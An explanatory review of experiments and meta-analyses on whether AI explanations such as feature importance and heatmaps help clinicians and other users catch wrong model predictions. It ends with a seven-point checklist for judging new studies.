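Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five senior experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and a choice scored 1 if the experts considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. The clinicians judged five cases alone and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and a third were poor choices, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

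Every clinician saw recommendations with four different displays during the experiment. One had no explanation, one had a placebo sentence saying that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, one showed four features from the patient's history, and one showed rules of thumb for prescribing.

| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
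|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation and 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation (p = 0.004). This fall is the result that gets quoted, but it combines the effect of the wrong recommendation with the effect of the explanation. Wrong recommendations without an explanation lowered the score to 0.298, so the explanation accounts for only the remaining 0.036. The published intervals imply that this difference could be anywhere from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.03. The study is good evidence that wrong advice does harm and that feature-based explanations don't prevent it, but weak evidence that they make the harm worse.

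It is also a milder test than the *JAMA* study. The features came from the patient's own history, so none looked as odd as a highlighted collarbone. Clinicians could catch the error only by knowing that the drug was wrong for the patient.

The clinicians in this experiment lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They scored 0.356 with the recommendations, almost exactly what they scored without them, whereas someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they weren't familiar with it at all, and greater familiarity went with slightly lower scores. Knowing about machine learning seems to have made people dismissive of the advice without making them better at judging it.

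These scores depend on agreement with five experts from one region of the United States. Jacobs and colleagues also recruited participants through social media over two days, offering a $20 gift card, so the participants' expertise is less certain than in a study run inside a hospital.

### Doses with no right answer

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data either alone or with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose and the five most important features.

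The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without the features and 85 ml per hour with them. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount in both cases. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors benefited, which was also a limitation of the agreement rate in the income experiment. The shift also counts moves in either direction, so it doesn't show how often doctors moved towards the AI's suggestion.

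Several doctors commented that some of the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible. The way the researchers computed the features suggests that these doctors may have been reacting to the explanation method rather than catching the model using the wrong inputs. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group, and the explanation listed the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A patient can be close to average on something that has no bearing on the dose, so the list could look odd, and lead a doctor to reject the dose, even if the recommendation was excellent.

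More experienced doctors didn't treat the advice very differently from less experienced ones. The correlation between years of experience and how far a doctor's dose was from the AI's was 0.001 for fluid and −0.086 for the vasopressor. Ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't predict who followed the AI either.

The same team then ran a more realistic test, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. They set doses for six patients, before and after a large screen showed the AI's advice and four explanations, including feature importance. For two of the patients, the AI recommended a dangerous overdose or underdose.

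Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704. The paper attributes nearly all of the increase to the recommendation. The average for an explanation rose from 75 to 94. If that average applies to each of the four explanations, together they account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, which is more than the paper's wording implies. With 19 doctors, the interval for the rise in the average runs from about −4 to 42, so the study can't show whether doctors turned to the explanations when something looked wrong.

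Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors couldn't have used them to detect the error. The doctors' final vasopressor doses were still much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), partly because the unsafe doses were extreme. For fluid, the distances were about the same (155 and 171 ml per hour). Doctors who rejected a dose must have relied on their own knowledge of what a reasonable dose is.

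### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested the same AI advice with and without an explanation. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with an AI's dose, then with the dose and an explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the explanation added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice may have helped because the clinicians saw the same patients each time. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10.

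In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that features appeared with the wrong contributions, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The AI's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for the four junior clinicians.

These explanations were faulty, but the researchers had not tampered with the doses. The experiment therefore tests whether a bad explanation confuses clinicians or makes them rely too little on good advice, not whether they can use an explanation to catch a bad dose. The "benefit" score also combines accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less sure after reading a nonsensical explanation would score lower.

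Another part of the project matters more for error detection. He and colleagues added constraints to their explanations to make them agree with medical knowledge. One patient's blood glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, which the original explanation counted as a reason for a lower dose and the constrained version counted as a reason for a higher one. With the constraints, the share of experts' chosen features that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the dose-prediction model did not change. If it did treat the rise in glucose as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation had exposed a flaw that the constraint then hid. Making explanations more plausible can therefore remove evidence that experts need to detect a model's errors.

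### Fifty-one imaging studies, six tests of safety

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of clinical evidence. It reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used feature importance in some form, and 33 had ten clinicians or fewer.

Of the 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, 25 reported a benefit, but only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two of these six found a benefit, one had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. Both positive studies used displays designed to counter overreliance, such as explanations supporting different answers. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its prediction was deliberately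 wrong.

The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but some of that improvement came from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. In one of those studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The heatmap accounted for at most 0.8 of the six percentage points gained, and its effect was not statistically significant.

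### Why obvious flaws didn't put clinicians off

The *JAMA* study's result needs the most explaining, because its heatmaps did show the flaw. There are at least four possible reasons they helped so little.

Clinicians may not have looked at the explanations, and the study didn't track their attention. In the eye-tracking study, doctors looked at the feature-importance display 3.3 times as much as its size on the screen would predict, so they didn't ignore it. But they looked at it less, relative to its size, than at the other three explanations. A chart takes less time to read than text, so a short look may have been enough.

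The display may have been unfamiliar to the clinicians. AuntMinnie reports that two thirds of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics. Someone who has never heard of a model diagnosing pneumonia from age may take highlighted bones for a technical quirk. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, however, warning people about shortcuts made no difference to the median rating of a defective model shown with heatmaps.

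The highlights may also have been too coarse. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. To infer from highlighted collarbones that the model is using age, a clinician has to think of bone density and then of its link to age. The COPD bias is even harder to identify from a heatmap, because a filter that changes the whole image leaves no particular location to highlight. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists found attribution maps of the prostate hard to interpret, so experience with medical images doesn't guarantee that someone can interpret heatmaps of them.

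Finally, clinicians may have understood the heatmap but still trusted the score, with some reason, since the scores for the other two diagnoses came from a decent model. A follow-up by the same group shows that scores can mislead clinicians even without a heatmap. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians similar cases. On diagnoses that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's scores.

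Hiding the wrong scores and showing a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw this message left more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians who worked without AI did. The message still seems to have influenced them, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it gave no information about whether the patient was ill. Clinicians may also find it hard to disregard a score of 90 on the basis of highlighted patches on an X-ray.

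The existing data can't settle which of these reasons matters most, but an experiment could separate them. It would keep the biased models and the prediction-only group from the *JAMA* study, add a group with ordinary heatmaps, and randomise other clinicians to one of these changes:

| Possible reason | Change | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | Clinicians must say which region the heatmap highlights before they diagnose | They catch more errors once they have to look |
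| Unfamiliar display | Practice cases with feedback, including some from a biased model | They catch more errors after practice |
| Too coarse | A sentence replaces the heatmap: "This score depends mainly on the patient's age" | They catch more errors with the sentence |
| Trust in the score | The same sentence, and clinicians must say whether it is a good reason | They call it a bad reason and follow the score anyway |

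All the groups should also see correct scores from the biased model, such as a high pneumonia score for an 82-year-old who has pneumonia. Otherwise, a group that learned to reject every score based on age would appear to have learned to detect errors.

Suppose each clinician in such an experiment judges three wrong scores and gets about 62% of them right without help. Detecting a five-point improvement with 80% probability would take about 480 clinicians per group, and more if we account for the similarity between one person's answers. The *JAMA* study had about 230 per group. Detecting a ten-point improvement, which would undo most of the damage from the biased model, would take about 115 per group.

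### What case files can't show about practice

Vignettes let researchers show many clinicians the same wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. But a clinician answering a web survey can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or see whether the patient improves overnight. She also can't order another test when she disagrees with the AI, as many doctors probably would. In practice, an odd explanation might be useful just because it prompts a doctor to order that test, and a survey that records only the diagnosis would miss this.

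She also uses the AI for six cases in one sitting. A doctor who used the biased pneumonia model for a year might notice, with or without a heatmap, that it flags nearly every patient over 80. She might also grow so used to accurate scores that she stops checking them. Half of the AI cases in the *JAMA* study contained a biased score, so the study can't show how alert clinicians would be if such scores were rare.

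In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the usual shortage of time in clinical practice to make errors from overreliance worse. But clinicians at work may also pay less attention to an AI than survey participants do. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations in real time with real patients. Its 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps from an accurate model and didn't change their diagnoses. If doctors ignore the AI altogether, its errors do little harm, but patients also don't benefit from its correct predictions.

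## Judging the studies together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Each participant chose from a fixed set of answers and worked under only one condition. The explanations were feature importance, similar examples, or counterfactuals, which show how a case would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

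### What the two averages measure

Accuracy means different things on easy and hard tasks, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

g = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of people's accuracy.

| People with predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | g | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
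| People without AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| People with predictions only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce.

The 0.52 mostly measures the benefit of the prediction, because people without AI had neither a prediction nor an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) also tested people who had predictions without explanations, so the two benefits can be separated. In its income task, people were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with predictions, and 73% with predictions and short rules explaining them. Six of the nine percentage points gained therefore came from the prediction. Comparing explanations with predictions alone counts only the other three points, which gives g = (73 − 70) / 10.6 = 0.28.

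A g of 0.09 is about one extra right answer in 100 if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is roughly typical of these studies. That gain doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger meta-analysis, looks more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to pool 420 papers on generative AI and found that AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this again compares people who had AI with people who had none, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as having better AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations.

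### How the estimate changed from 2022 to 2026

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first synthesis of this kind and covered nine articles. Haag published a smaller version of his own analysis in 2024 as *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*.

| | Articles | g against no AI | g against predictions only |
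|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimated benefit of explanations hardly changed, but it became statistically significant in 2026 because more data narrowed the interval. The three estimates share some experiments, so they are not independent.

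The 2022 figure of 0.07 is weak evidence about feature importance, because only four of the eleven comparisons behind it tested feature importance, and their effects ranged from −0.49 to 0.01. Two others, with a fifth of the total weight, tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as a form of explanation.

### Larger gains in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that its methods distorted its result. He used a checklist from medical research that covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they dropped participants afterwards, whether data were missing, how they measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. These are the results for explanations against predictions only:

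| Risk of bias | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The differences between the rows are statistically significant (p = 0.02). (Haag also gives p = 0.02 for the middle row on its own, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero.)

A small bias can produce an effect of this size. Suppose 100 people see explanations that have no effect on their accuracy. Ninety of them are right 70% of the time, and the other ten click at random and are right 50% of the time, so the average is 68%. If the researchers drop those ten for failing a question about the explanation, the average rises to 70%. The group without explanations never got that question, so it keeps its random clickers and stays at 68%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2-point difference gives g = 0.2, more than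 twice the pooled effect.

When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Bias therefore affects the average's statistical significance more than its size. However, only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, supplying nine of the 68 comparisons, and they may have used different tasks from the rest. In the comparison with people without AI, low-risk studies had the higher estimate, at 0.62 versus 0.37 for those with some concerns, though that difference could be due to chance.

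### Does the type of explanation matter?

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49). The effect size (g) was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, compared with showing predictions only. He concludes that the type doesn't systematically affect performance, but the data are too imprecise to show this. The interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so examples could be harmful, or their benefit could be more than twice the estimate for feature importance.

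The categories are also broad. "Examples" includes displays that show the model's past mistakes and displays that don't, and this difference seemed to matter in the think-aloud study.

### How an average near zero can hide help and harm

Alufaisan and colleagues also tested their rules on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Accuracy was 63.9% when people saw only the model's predictions and 60.0% when they also saw the rules, a g of −0.55. The same kind of explanation had a g of 0.28 in the income task.

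A prediction interval shows how much the true effect is likely to vary from one study to another. For explanations compared with predictions alone, Schemmer and colleagues give an interval from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag doesn't report one, but we can estimate it from his figures as roughly −0.35 to 0.5 if we treat the comparisons as equally precise. Most of this variation comes from five unusual results, and I² falls from 50% to 15% without them, although removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

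Help and harm can also cancel out within a single study. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. In half of the cases, the highlighted feature works the way people expect, as education does for income. In the other half it works the opposite way, like the word "problems" in positive reviews. Explanations prompt people to act on these expectations. The numbers here are invented, with 100 cases per column:

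| | No explanation | Explanation, intuition right | Explanation, intuition wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right predictions rejected | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 72% |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Averaged over both halves, people are right 80% of the time with or without explanations. Both groups also reject 40% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones, so even separate results for right and wrong predictions would show no effect. Only a researcher who had measured people's intuitions and checked them against the data would notice that the explanations helped in one half and hurt in the other.

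The result of such a study depends on which cases the researchers pick. Explanations raise accuracy to 84% if intuitions are right in three quarters of the cases, but lower it to 76% if intuitions are right in only one quarter. In a meta-analysis of those two studies, the average effect would be zero.

Telling people the right answer after each case might help them learn which of their intuitions to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten gave participants such feedback. They compared the performance of person and AI together with that of whichever did better alone. With explanations, g was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when participants got feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they didn't. None of the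 papers randomly assigned people to get feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

### Can people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld's theory of why most explanations don't help is that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they make an answer easy to verify. For example, suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws its path, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

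Feature-importance explanations usually don't help people detect model errors. They show which features led a model to its answer, but those features can really support an answer that is wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. A model calls the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words really are positive, so they can't show the reader that the answer is wrong.

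They accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they expect this to be rare. As with the huskies, a prediction made for a bad reason may still be right. And someone who correctly rejects a prediction still has to solve the problem herself, so she saves no time.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier papers. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, none of which used feature importance. In all five, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair didn't. In the remaining three the pair did, but people did as well with only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The results match Fok and Weld's classification perfectly, but they classified the explanations when the results were already known.

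*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test because it varied how hard the answer was to check. In the first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The paths reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones.

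Explanations reduced overreliance only when they saved people a lot of work compared with solving the maze themselves, even though people could verify the answer in all three maze sizes. Further experiments supported this cost-benefit account. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to read, and it also fell when right answers earned more money.

Research on language models fits this pattern. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against documents. They were faster with either retrieved passages or explanations written by a language model than when they searched the whole document. But the explanations made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people were better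 at finding the faulty step in a model's reasoning when it was presented as an interactive graph than as ordinary text.

The theory is less convincing as a claim about what explanations must do. In the think-aloud study, two similar cases with their true answers helped people catch errors without proving any prediction wrong. Fok and Weld say that verification is a matter of degree, so they could count this as partial verification. But if anything that makes an answer seem more or less likely to be right counts, the theory nearly reduces to the claim that explanations help when they help people judge the answer. To avoid this, researchers should measure verifiability beforehand, for example by comparing how long people take to check an answer with the explanation and how long they take to solve the problem alone.

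Fok and Weld also point out that people need some knowledge of a task to verify an answer. This brings their theory close to the framework of Chen, Feng and colleagues. Everyone who solves mazes knows that a path can't cross a wall, and this intuition is always right. Beliefs about age and income are much less reliable, so an odd highlight is much weaker evidence of an error than a line through a wall.

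### How to judge a new study

Someone reading a new study of explanations can check seven things:

1. Is there a group that saw the same predictions without explanations? If not, the study can't show what the explanations added.
2. Does the study have true answers? Without them, it can't show that explanations helped. Single cases can still mislead. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records, only one of whom defaults. Someone who accepts the same prediction for both will be wrong once, through no fault of her own. It is better to compare people's results over many cases with the best that anyone could do using the information on the screen.
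3. Did the researchers measure people's intuitions before showing them explanations, and check whether those intuitions were right? If not, an average of zero could be hiding both help and harm.
4. Are there separate results for right and wrong predictions? *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, has a suitable design, in which people with each type of explanation see both correct and incorrect advice. If explanations make people reject more of both, they have probably just made people suspicious.
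5. What share of the predictions were wrong, and how does this compare with the model's normal error rate? If the study added errors, readers should reweight the results before deciding whether the explanations would be useful in practice.
6. Was the study large enough? To have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.09, researchers would need about 1,900 people per group. The studies in Haag's main comparison had about 57 per group on average, enough to detect only effects of about 0.5. A small study that finds "no significant effect" therefore tells us little. The number of wrong predictions matters too, because error detection can't be measured well with only three or four.
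7. Did the researchers preregister the study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data? Vasconcelos and colleagues did, and had predicted that paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes as well as large ones. Readers can see that the prediction for medium mazes failed. A low risk-of-bias rating from Haag doesn't guarantee preregistration, because he didn't mark studies down if a missing plan was their only problem.
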